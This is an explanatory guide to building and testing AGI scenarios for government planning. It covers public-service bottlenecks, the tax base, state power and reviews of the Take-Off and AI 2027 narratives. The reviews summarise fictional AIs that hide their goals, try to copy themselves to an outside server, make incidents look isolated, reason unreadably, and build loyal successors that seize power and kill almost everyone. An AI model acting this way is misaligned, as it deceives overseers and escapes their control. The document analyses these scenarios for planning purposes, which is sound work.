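Some delays exist to protect people, and AI can't remove them by working faster. American agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a major rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. European data protection law generally lets people refuse a fully automated decision that has serious consequences for them. Britain relaxed its version in 2025, but people can still ask for a human to intervene. In most countries, a judge or tribunal member has to hear an appeal.

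The bottleneck formula from laboratory science also applies to government. The table assumes that AI makes everything except the bottleneck ten times faster. The contract figures are the longest GAO heard about, and the others are illustrative.

| Process | Usual length | Time AI cannot shorten | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed benefit claim | 30 days | 1 day for an official's check | 4 days | 7.7 times |
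| Major American regulation | 24 months | 4 months for comments and notice | 6 months | 4 times |
| New AI contract | 24 months | 12 months for approval | 13 months | 1.8 times |
| Disputed benefit claim | 12 months | 6 months' wait for a hearing | 7 months | 1.8 times |

An agency can shorten its own approval process, but only a legislature can abolish a notice period set by statute. Under the no-policy-change assumption, the writer has to leave such laws in the home country unchanged.

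Faster decisions can also lengthen the queue at the next step. Suppose an office decides a million claims a year, 2% of claimants appeal, and the tribunals can hear 25,000 cases a year. The tribunals can handle all 20,000 appeals. If AI then drafts appeals for free and 6% of claimants appeal, the backlog grows by 35,000 cases a year, even if the office decides every claim in minutes and makes no more mistakes than before. Scenario writers who assume faster decisions should therefore check whether the tribunals can keep up.

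### Public services in 2025 and 2026

Governments use AI widely, but few have reorganised around it. American agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. Brookings calculates that this was 69% more than in 2024, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it uses a lower count for 2024. Among uses whose stage of development was reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires.

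In late 2024 and early 2025, British trials measured how much time staff saved with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports an average of 26 minutes a day among 20,000 officials. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, but that trial focused on central office staff rather than those who deal with the public.

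Saved minutes don't automatically lead to better or cheaper services. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most kinds of task, even after subtracting time that staff had spent on outputs they never used and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. But it found no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without the tool had noticed no improvement. These assistants are now two years old and far weaker than today's agents, so the trials are poor evidence of what AGI could do in an office. They are better evidence that managers have to change something before saved time improves results.

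Such savings are far from a transformation, as a rough calculation shows. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a British civil servant's usual day. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* puts the cost of Britain's 6.2 million public employees at £260 billion. If all of them saved 6% of their time and the government cut its pay bill to match, it would save about £15 billion a year.

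The National Audit Office says that the government expects £45 billion a year from AI and other digital technology. But *Public Sector*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Lloyd, 2026), calls that figure an estimate of opportunity, not a forecast or a committed saving. Up to £36 billion of it would come from simplifying and automating services, which requires much more than giving staff an assistant. The Treasury's own benchmark is far lower, at a net saving of about 1.5% by 2028–29, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. A scenario that includes the full £45 billion by 2030 assumes that the government will succeed in simplifying and automating services, which the Copilot trials did not test.

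The best evidence for speed comes from redesigned services. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* credits AI agents in Virginia with cutting permit times by nearly 80%. The agents scanned regulatory documents, so simpler rules may explain part of the gain. Cognizant, which sells such systems, reports in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026) that a South Korean assistant that helps people find public services handled 30 million conversations between March and June 2026, and that 54.9% of users went on to apply for something it had recommended. The assistant makes applying easier, but these figures don't show that officials decide any faster.

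The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target. It plans to move half of its government services and operations to AI agents within two years and to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. If it does this without a surge in errors or complaints, EY's picture of 2030 will look much more plausible, at least for a small, centralised state.

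### A tax base that shrinks as output grows

AI can help a government agency work while reducing the tax revenue that funds it. Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. AI then raises output to 130, but labour income falls to 45 while capital income rises to 85. In the last column, 25 of that capital income goes untaxed to foreign AI companies.

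| | Before | After | After, with 25 going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Labour income, taxed at 30% | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Capital income taxed at home, at 15% | 40 | 85 | 60 |
| Revenue | 24 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 20% | 17% |

If all profits are taxed at home, revenue rises by about 2, but revenue as a share of output falls by 4 percentage points. Workers lose 10.5 in income after tax. If a government with an initially balanced budget replaces half of that loss and holds its other spending constant, it runs a deficit of 3, or 2.3% of output. If its other spending instead grows in line with output, perhaps because voters expect better hospitals in a richer country, the deficit reaches 7.8% of output.

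In theory, a higher tax on capital could close either gap. The rate would have to rise from 15% to 18.5% for the smaller deficit and to 27% for the larger one, which is still below the rate on labour. But Barhoumi and colleagues warn that higher corporate taxes may offset only part of the loss, because companies can move their capital and countries compete to attract it. They advise against a blunt "robot tax" and prefer taxing unusually high profits and individuals' capital income.

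Real tax systems depend on labour too. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 49% of American federal revenue came from individual income taxes, which include some tax on dividends and capital gains. Payroll taxes brought in 35% and corporate income taxes 11%. The average rich country is better protected because it gets about 30% of its revenue from taxes on goods and services, which capital owners also pay when they spend, though they pay little if they save most of their gains.

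Published projections point in the same direction as the example. Cognizant summarises modelling by the Yale Budget Lab in which AI-driven growth raises American federal revenue, but by considerably less than if labour had kept its share of income. Participants in the IMF's exercise expected the worst pressure with rapid adoption and in countries that mostly consume AI services. The last column of the table shows why: once more than 15 of the extra profits go abroad untaxed, the government collects less money than before, although its economy is 30% larger.

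The example is too extreme for 2030. On the fast adoption path described earlier, output grows by about 16% in 2029 and 2030, and AI displaces 5% of workers. If wages don't change, labour income falls to 57 and revenue is 22.4% of output. Most of the squeeze on revenue would come in the 2030s, so a scenario that stops in 2030 will understate it.

Debt could cause trouble earlier. Global public debt was just under 94% of GDP in 2025. A 30% rise in output would by itself cut that ratio to 72%, but interest rates may rise before the growth arrives. If new borrowing cost 5 percentage points more and governments refinanced a sixth of their debt each year, the extra interest would be about 0.8% of GDP in the first year and 2.4% by the third. The bond market's reaction to AI so far suggests that rates could fall instead, so a team should try both a rise and a fall.

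### A state that becomes too strong or too weak

Faster administration and weaker public finances would also change the balance between a state and its citizens. Bullock and colleagues start from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

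A state could become too strong because AI makes surveillance and enforcement easy. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, for instance, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, something human drivers often do without penalty. Enforcing laws this strictly against everyone would be oppressive, even if a democracy had passed them. AI could also concentrate decisions in one central system, so a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer officials.

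The state could become too weak if AGI spreads faster among companies, individuals and criminals than among public bodies. People outside government could use it to build financial structures or false identities that officials can't untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than an agency can follow.

This argument is mostly theory, but recent events fit both halves of it. Whether AI strengthened the state depended on whether the government or attackers found security flaws first. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were signs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. The next day, the government said its own AI tools had found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments and that it had fixed all the critical ones, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more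 than 1,300 security flaws*.

A state can also gain power over its citizens while losing power to companies. Bullock and his co-authors cite research suggesting that industrial employment favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AGI replaces most workers, strikes lose much of their force, and a government that depends on a few AI companies for revenue has more reason to please them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and treats it as a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very damaging. A team can include this as an alternative ending rather than the centre of the scenario.

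### Who controls the leading systems

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins from the possibility that a company, a country or a coalition builds AGI first. Scenario planners have to choose which one does, and how far the state can direct a private developer. The government might only be a customer, or it might see unreleased models, restrict who can use them, or take over the company.

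*Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a forum post on American policy, argues that existing law probably allows Washington to take control of AGI as a military technology, and that informal steering would be easier still. But a government that seized a developer would still need the developer's staff to stay and run the laboratory. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

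The British Take-Off scenario assumes that the US government forms a partnership with its leading AI companies and that China nationalises its AI sector. As of December 2026, private companies still ran the leading laboratories in both countries. Anthropic, for example, decided which parts of METR's November assessment the public could read. But a scenario can include deep military use of AI without nationalisation. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro.

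### Dependence on a few firms

EY puts dependence on a dominant supplier in its Collapse scenario, but it could easily develop within Transform. Contractors helped build 72% of the AI uses that American agencies have fully deployed and described in enough detail to classify. A supplier that an agency can't replace can also raise its price. The US Army received proposals of around $300,000 a year per vehicle for AI targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. GAO reports that the Army refused. It could do so because the vehicles did not yet depend on the software. A benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers would find it much harder to refuse.

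The events of late 2026 suggest that an oligopoly is more likely than a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, so neither was the only company with that ability. Competition between them helps a government agency only if it can switch suppliers, which requires portable data, staff who understand the system and a contract that lets the agency leave. A scenario should state how long switching takes and what the agency does in the meantime.

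### Rivalry and countries without a frontier developer

Rivalry between the US and China affects both the pace of AI and who may use it. A team has to choose the size of the lead, whether the leader restricts exports of chips and models, and whether the two governments can still agree on anything. The length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every four to five months. At that pace, a one-year lead means AI that can complete tasks five to eight times longer. That could help a great deal in cyberattacks but very little in a dispute over territory, so the writer should say what advantage the lead brings.

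Governments may also act before AGI exists. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* notes that many observers already see chip export controls, AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and huge investments in computing as signs of strategic competition. It quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as planners had once thought. This weakens the Centre for Future Generations' assumption that a government race starts only once AI can speed up AI research.

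Most countries will not own the leading AI systems. RAND Europe warns that the EU may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and being marginalised economically and strategically. It recommends that von der Leyen commission a report on AGI preparedness, and it counts Europe's large economy, regulatory capacity and research base as strengths. Smaller countries have less to bargain with. The Emirates' plan shows that a government can adopt AI quickly without having a leading developer in the country, but quick adoption means that more services stop if a supplier or its government withdraws access.

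A scenario for a country whose government relies on a foreign AI system should specify the price of access, the delay before new models become available and the chance of losing access. A team can test what losing access would do by removing the system from the scenario for a month and asking which payments, hospital services and border checks would continue. If ministries could switch suppliers within weeks at a similar price, the scenario overstates their dependence.

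## Writing the story and checking that it holds together

After a team chooses its assumptions about AI, science, the economy and the state, it has to turn them into a single story with dates. Two effects that each look plausible may be incompatible, or may have to happen in the wrong order. The Government Office for Science wrote its Take-Off scenario around a set of scores, while a small group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time.

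### Take-Off, claim by claim

The turning point in Take-Off, a narrative by the Government Office for Science, comes in 2029, when leading AI systems begin to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI has also automated AI research, so each generation improves rapidly on the last. The table lists the claims in the narrative and the assumptions behind each one.

| Score | Claim for 2030 | Main assumptions | What the story does not explain |
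|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 5 | AI outperforms experts and fits decades of scientific breakthroughs into years | AI research speeds itself up, and chips keep improving | When AI takes over AI research, and how experiments keep pace |
| Distribution 2 | The US government and its leading companies control the best systems | Washington acts quickly | Why Britain keeps its access |
| Security 1 | The leading AI hides its goals and controls critical systems | Training produces goals that nobody intended or noticed | Why nobody keeps a fallback |
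| Adoption 4 | The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom | AI is much cheaper than staff, and firms reorganise quickly | Who buys the extra output |
| Displacement 5 | Unemployment is above recession levels | Firms mostly replace staff, and only half of those replaced find new work | How firms do this in under two years |
| Cooperation 1 | An arms race is as tense as the Cold War | Even a small lead could disable an enemy's defences | Why neither side manages to negotiate a truce |

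The office lists some of these assumptions in an annex. Investment in chips accelerates, AI costs much less than an employee, and neither regulation nor a public backlash stops firms from using it. Britain also keeps its access to foreign models, which is optimistic for a scenario that scores 1 for cooperation.

The timeline is tight. The public gets systems about six months behind the best ones, so most firms could first use expert-level AI in mid-2029. That leaves 18 months for the technology to cause both a boom and mass unemployment. Even if AGI were available from January 2029 and adoption followed the ten-year path, only about 15% of firms would be using it by the end of 2030.

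The claim about science has a similar problem. The office says clinical trials move at unprecedented speed but remain a bottleneck, so the benefits promised "across all fields" would come later in medicine.

The economic boom in the Take-Off scenario needs the most justification. In another scenario, Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce consumer demand so much that they cancel almost all the growth AI was expected to bring. Job losses are even worse in Take-Off, but luxury spending and heavy investment keep the economy growing. The office doesn't show that these would be large enough to offset the lost demand.

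A rough calculation, leaving out government, shows what they would have to achieve. Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend 95% of it, while owners earn 40 and spend half. Households then buy 77, and investment makes up the other 23. Two years of 4% growth raise output to 108. If workers' income falls to 55 and owners' income rises to 53, households buy 79, so investment has to rise by about 27%. If 8 of the owners' 53 goes abroad, households buy only 75, and investment and net exports together have to be 45% higher than the original investment. Building data centres might fill that gap in the United States. It is harder to see what would fill it in Britain, where, in Transformation Economy, the office expects energy prices and planning rules to hold back data centres.

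The office's annex says that existing safety methods could prove adequate or that the safety problem could be fundamental. Take-Off assumes the worse case, which leads to the loss of control. A leaked memo suggests that the AI tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the warning because they fear losing the race and the AI makes each incident look isolated. Their reaction is believable if a rival is close behind. The story would be stronger if it explained who gave the AI control of critical systems and what they were told.

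Many of these details also appear in *AI 2027*, which came out 14 months earlier. Both stories have a leaked memo, limited access for the Five Eyes allies, people who talk to AI for hours a day, and a small lead that could leave an enemy "blind and defenceless". The office probably drew on the earlier story, so readers shouldn't count the two as independent support for each other.

### How the forecasters wrote AI 2027

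Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

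The authors also published forecasts of computing power, AI's goals, the arrival of superhuman coding and the speed of takeoff. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that the story's dates came only partly from these forecasts. The team finished the computing forecast early and put its numbers into the story. The forecasts of coding and takeoff came later and influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work.

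When work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but it was no longer any author's median. A team can avoid this mismatch by drafting its story in relative dates, such as "one year after AI takes over AI research", and adding the calendar years last.

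The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its research multiplier is how many times faster it makes algorithmic progress with AI than it would without it. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Event | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses its AI widely for research | 1.5 |
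| January 2027 | AI is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's researchers have nothing useful left to add | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses people at all AI research tasks | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of a new model work at 50 times human speed | 50 |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task | Not given |

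In the story, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from computing power, which grows at its usual rate. The tenfold multiplier in June therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

If each of the story's multipliers holds until the next and the last holds until December, OpenBrain makes about 22 years of algorithmic progress in 2027. The authors give an example in which ordinary research would reach hard limits after five to ten years. To go further, OpenBrain needs a new kind of AI. In the story, one arrives in November, when the AI works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable code. Superintelligence in December therefore depends on a breakthrough that no trend line predicts. The authors say that their forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower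 or faster.

### Two endings

In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against the company. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI then designs a successor loyal to itself, which manages a huge build-up of robots and factories in 2028 and 2029 and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the alternative ending, the company slows down for a few months, adopts a safer design and ends up with AI that does what people want. The scenario team wrote this ending second, partly because a single ending would have made them look too certain. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but could not find believable politics for it. That failed attempt showed them how much their hopeful ending relies on a quick technical solution.

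When the interviewer asked why a superintelligent AI would wait two years before taking over, Lifland said it would want to be sure it could survive without people, but that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing. The story also assumes that by spring 2027 AI reasons in a form that people can't read. The authors concede that if AI still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice its hidden goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

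### A curve that reaches infinity

One of the two models behind the forecast of superhuman coding extends METR's time horizons. Lifland gave equal weight to steady exponential growth and to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived an equation for the faster curve:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

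The forecasters set the starting horizon, H₀, to 15 minutes (at 80% success) and the length of the first doubling, T₀, to 4.5 months. Each later doubling shortens by a fraction α, which they set to 10%. The horizon then becomes infinite after T₀/α, or 45 months, whatever the value of H₀.

The table shows how long the curve takes to reach tasks that would take a person ten working years, which is Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder. It does not account for AI speeding up research.

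| Reduction per doubling (α) | Months from 15 minutes | Months from 15 nanoseconds | Months until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 234 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 84 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 | 30 |

When α is 10%, starting with AI 60 billion times worse delays the result by only eight months. The curve therefore depends heavily on α and very little on what AI can do now. Yet the forecasters set α at 10% without allowing for any uncertainty, and titotal found their reasons weak.

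Lifland replied with two arguments for growth faster than exponential. If AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can never happen through steady doubling. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because planning and correcting mistakes help with all long tasks. titotal doubts the second argument, since AI can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the horizon would become infinite. Lifland concedes that setting the shape of the curve is one of the method's biggest limitations and says he did it mainly from intuition.

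The forecasters corrected several errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. These corrections and a few smaller changes moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters rejected the broader criticism that such modelling isn't worth doing, arguing that people who have to plan would otherwise rely on intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but readers had seen simulations and precise-looking charts beside a gripping story, and many could not have known how much the forecast depended on a single guess.

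### Twenty months of revisions

After publication, the forecasts moved later and then earlier again. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was about 2035. News outlets treated the later dates as a postponed doomsday. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon") quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray. He said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete change.

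In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", AI that an AI company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and said they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

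The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the part of the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and all now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. But the scenario as a whole had not come true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%.

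Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a ministry can't rewrite its plans every quarter. It can instead move the story's main date two years earlier and two years later, and check which conclusions still hold.

### From a table to a draft

A short example shows how a team can build and check its own story. In it, an imaginary rich country buys its AI from abroad, and its government takes no new action. AI takes over AI research at the start of 2028 and becomes AGI a year later. The first draft contains several mistakes that are easy to make.

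| Year | Capability | Speed of AI research | Science | Economy | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI completes most month-long projects that a computer can check | Twice the pace of 2025 | Difficult proofs take weeks | 2% growth | Ministries use AI for drafting |
| 2028 | AI takes over AI research | Software quality doubles every six months | Laboratories choose better experiments | 2% growth, fewer junior jobs | The benefits office orders AI agents |
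| 2029 | AI matches experts at most cognitive tasks | The same | Some materials research goes twice as fast | 6% growth | Agents decide undisputed claims |
| 2030 | AI surpasses experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | The same | Patients receive the first drug designed by AGI | 9% growth, 15% of workers displaced | A new tax on AI profits pays for benefits |

**Does each effect follow its cause after a plausible delay?** The drug arrives too soon, because even with much faster trials it would take about four years. The story could instead use a drug that was already in trials in 2026. The benefits office also gets its agents sooner than an ordinary new contract would allow, but it could order them through an existing contract.

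**Do the quantities agree?** One estimate, by Whitfill and colleagues, is that software improves 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months. Twice that pace is a doubling every 3.3 months, so in the draft, AI research slows by almost half when AI takes it over. At three times the 2025 pace, software would double every 2.2 months. The team also has to decide when the doubling ends. Ten doublings would last until late 2029.

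The jobs figure is also wrong. It is the share of firms using AGI rather than the share of workers displaced, which is only about 5%.

**Who would try to stop it?** In the draft, nobody reacts to three years of upheaval. The scenario assumes no policy change, so the home government can't pass new laws and the tax has to be removed. But unions, courts, voters, foreign governments and the developer's staff can all still respond. *AI 2027* handles this better by including a whistleblower, angry legislators and a vote that would have been tied if one person had switched sides.

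A story that fits every outcome is too vague to test a plan, so it helps to name outcomes that would show the story is wrong. For example, if AI still fails most month-long projects at the end of 2027, it is no longer credible that AI will take over AI research in January 2028. If firms adopt AGI quickly but output barely grows, the economic assumptions are wrong.

After these corrections, the story might read as follows.

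By the end of 2027, AI completes most month-long projects whose results can be checked. In January 2028, it takes over AI research, which then runs at three times its 2025 pace. Mathematicians receive more proofs than they can read, while laboratories run about as many experiments as before but choose them better. Companies hire fewer junior staff. In 2029, AI matches experts at most cognitive tasks and the economy grows by 6%. The benefits office decides undisputed claims in four days, but appeals pile up at the tribunals. Late in the year, a chip shortage slows AI research. In 2030, bank and insurance workers strike over job cuts, and Washington delays exports of its newest models after a cyberattack. The economy still grows by 9%. AI has displaced about 5% of workers, tax revenue has fallen from 24% to 22.4% of output, and the first drugs designed by AGI are still in trials.

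### Why detail persuades

The finished story is easier to believe than the table but less likely to come true, because it adds the strike and the export delay, either of which might not happen. Five assumptions at 80% each gave a full transform scenario a 33% chance, and a sixth at 80% lowers that to 26%.

Steps in a story lower its overall probability less when they share a cause. Lifland expects takeoff to be fast if automated coding arrives soon, since both would mean that AI needs relatively little extra computing power and research to improve. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the five later steps has a 90% chance, the whole story has a 47% chance. But some details are much less likely, and Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that AI develops in *AI 2027*.

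A realistic story needs some surprises, even though any particular surprise is improbable. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will never include it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people easily misjudge how likely such stories are. Their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In one version of the experiment, about 85% of participants judged her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is called the conjunction error, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the first description can't be more likely than the second.

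In another experiment in the same paper, 115 professional forecasters each saw only one version of a question. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine. Critics have objected that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", but that can't explain the forecasters' estimates, because none of them saw the two versions side by side.

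Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the error much less often when asked how many of 100 people fitted a description than when asked for a percentage. A planning team could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole story happens.

Scenario exercises can also distort a complete set of probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each outcome could happen, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. This happened most among experts who drew on many ideas rather than one big theory. They were usually the better forecasters, but the exercise made their forecasts worse.

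A team that needs probabilities should therefore collect them before anyone reads the stories. If it collects them again afterwards, five mutually exclusive outcomes might receive 40%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but it doesn't remove any advantage the most vivid story gained over the others.

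## Testing policies with workshops and games

A scenario helps a government only if officials test something against it, such as a budget, a law or an emergency plan. The Government Office for Science recommends stress testing, backcasting (working backwards from a future the government wants) and asking what unexpected shocks would do.

### Stress tests, backcasting and shocks

In a stress test, officials ask how an existing or proposed policy would perform in each scenario. They identify what conditions would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change today to keep it working. An action that helps in several scenarios usually deserves priority.

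Backcasting starts with a desired outcome and works backward through the steps needed to reach it. Suppose a government wants everyone who loses a job to AI in 2030 to receive money within two weeks. It has to test the payment system on real claimants in 2029, pass any new law in 2028 and decide who qualifies in 2027. Listing the steps in this order quickly shows whether there is enough time. Officials then separate what they control, such as the payment system, from what they can only influence, such as a foreign AI company's prices. Backcasting drops the no-policy-change assumption because it is meant to work out what the government should do.

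A related method is "scenario scrutiny", in which people who propose a policy write out how it would work in practice. Lawfare covers it in a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2040*, his team's roadmap for delaying superintelligence.

A shock is an event that the scenario's writers did not expect, such as a policy failing, a trend stopping, or something improbable happening. The Government Office for Science gives an example of each. Safety checks that governments agreed with AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general system in every use. Large technology companies might stop catching up with whichever rival is ahead. Every country might support common safety standards. Even good news like this last example can upset a plan, for instance if a government has spent heavily on preparing for an arms race.

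### Unemployment insurance in three futures

The table tests a hypothetical country's unemployment insurance in three of the British scenarios. The insurance pays people who lose a job half the average wage for up to six months and is funded by contributions of 1.6% of wages. The descriptions of the job market come from the Government Office for Science, but the numbers are illustrative and are given per 100 people in the labour force.

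| | Slow (Slow Burn) | Steady (Augmented Growth) | Transform (Take-Off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Firms cut junior, routine posts or hire fewer people | Some workers lose their jobs, but many new roles appear | Half of displaced workers find no new job, and many sectors almost stop hiring beginners |
| Unemployed | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Unemployed and receiving the benefit | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost, in average wages | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
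| Contributions, in average wages | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Result | The fund balances | The fund needs a reserve | Contributions cover less than half the cost, and half of the unemployed get nothing |

In the transform column, the insurance leaves many unemployed people without benefits even if the treasury covers the deficit. Many have been out of work for more than six months, and young people who never found a first job haven't paid any contributions. Paying all 12 unemployed people would cost 6 average wages and raise the contribution rate to 6.8%. This would make people more expensive to employ just as they compete with cheap AI, so the government would probably need another source of money.

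The insurance has a different weakness in Slow Burn, the slow future. It stops as soon as displaced workers start a new career, even though they often have to accept much lower pay. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference, would help them and the many people in Take-Off who find only worse-paid jobs. A team that had tested only the transform scenario might have put all its effort into longer benefits.

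The results depend on the assumed numbers, so the team should also look for the point at which the policy fails. In this example, contributions cover the cost only if no more than about 3 in every 100 people are claiming. An ordinary recession could push claims above that level, so the government has a reason to build a reserve whatever it believes about AI.

### The health department's version

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only three of the five scenarios. It turned the other uncertainties into questions about its own work. For adoption, it asked in part whether using AI would build British expertise or lock hospitals into one supplier's platform. For global cooperation, it asked whether Britain would build its AI or buy it. Its list of uncertainties leaves out labour displacement, but the department examined effects on the workforce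 in every scenario, along with effects on patients, equity, the health system and the care system.

The department also extended each scenario further into the future to put the system under more extreme strain. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and others, analysed the transcripts for common themes and revised the scenarios.

Asking the same questions about all three scenarios makes the answers easy to compare, and a clinician can tell whether a story fits how a hospital works. But such interviews are a weak check on the assumption about capability, which the department had already fixed. The published case study describes the method but doesn't name any policy that passed or failed.

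### The IMF's two sessions

The International Monetary Fund held a workshop on 11 December 2025 with separate sessions for the problem and the response to it. Barhoumi and colleagues report that about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups, each with two facilitators, and that each group discussed one of the two diffusion paths. In the first session, "Status Quo", participants worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing. In the second, "Governments Respond", they discussed policies.

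Both paths assumed that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies and knew that it was much faster than most economic forecasts. Because the timeline was assumed, the exercise provides no evidence about how likely such AI is, but the groups didn't have to spend the day arguing about it.

In the first session, participants expected the slower path to be hardest on the young, because licences, unions and political influence would protect older workers. On the faster path, they expected people who lost their jobs to default on loans, which would weaken banks. Migration from poorer to richer countries would probably fall as rich countries needed fewer workers. The effect on prices was uncertain, because automation would increase supply while unemployment reduced household demand.

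In the second session, they concluded that insurance linked to employment would work less well as jobs disappeared, a weakness also shown in the table above. They wanted benefits that could expand quickly and depend less on having had a formal job. They also suggested that central banks might have to consider emergency lending to important financial firms other than banks.

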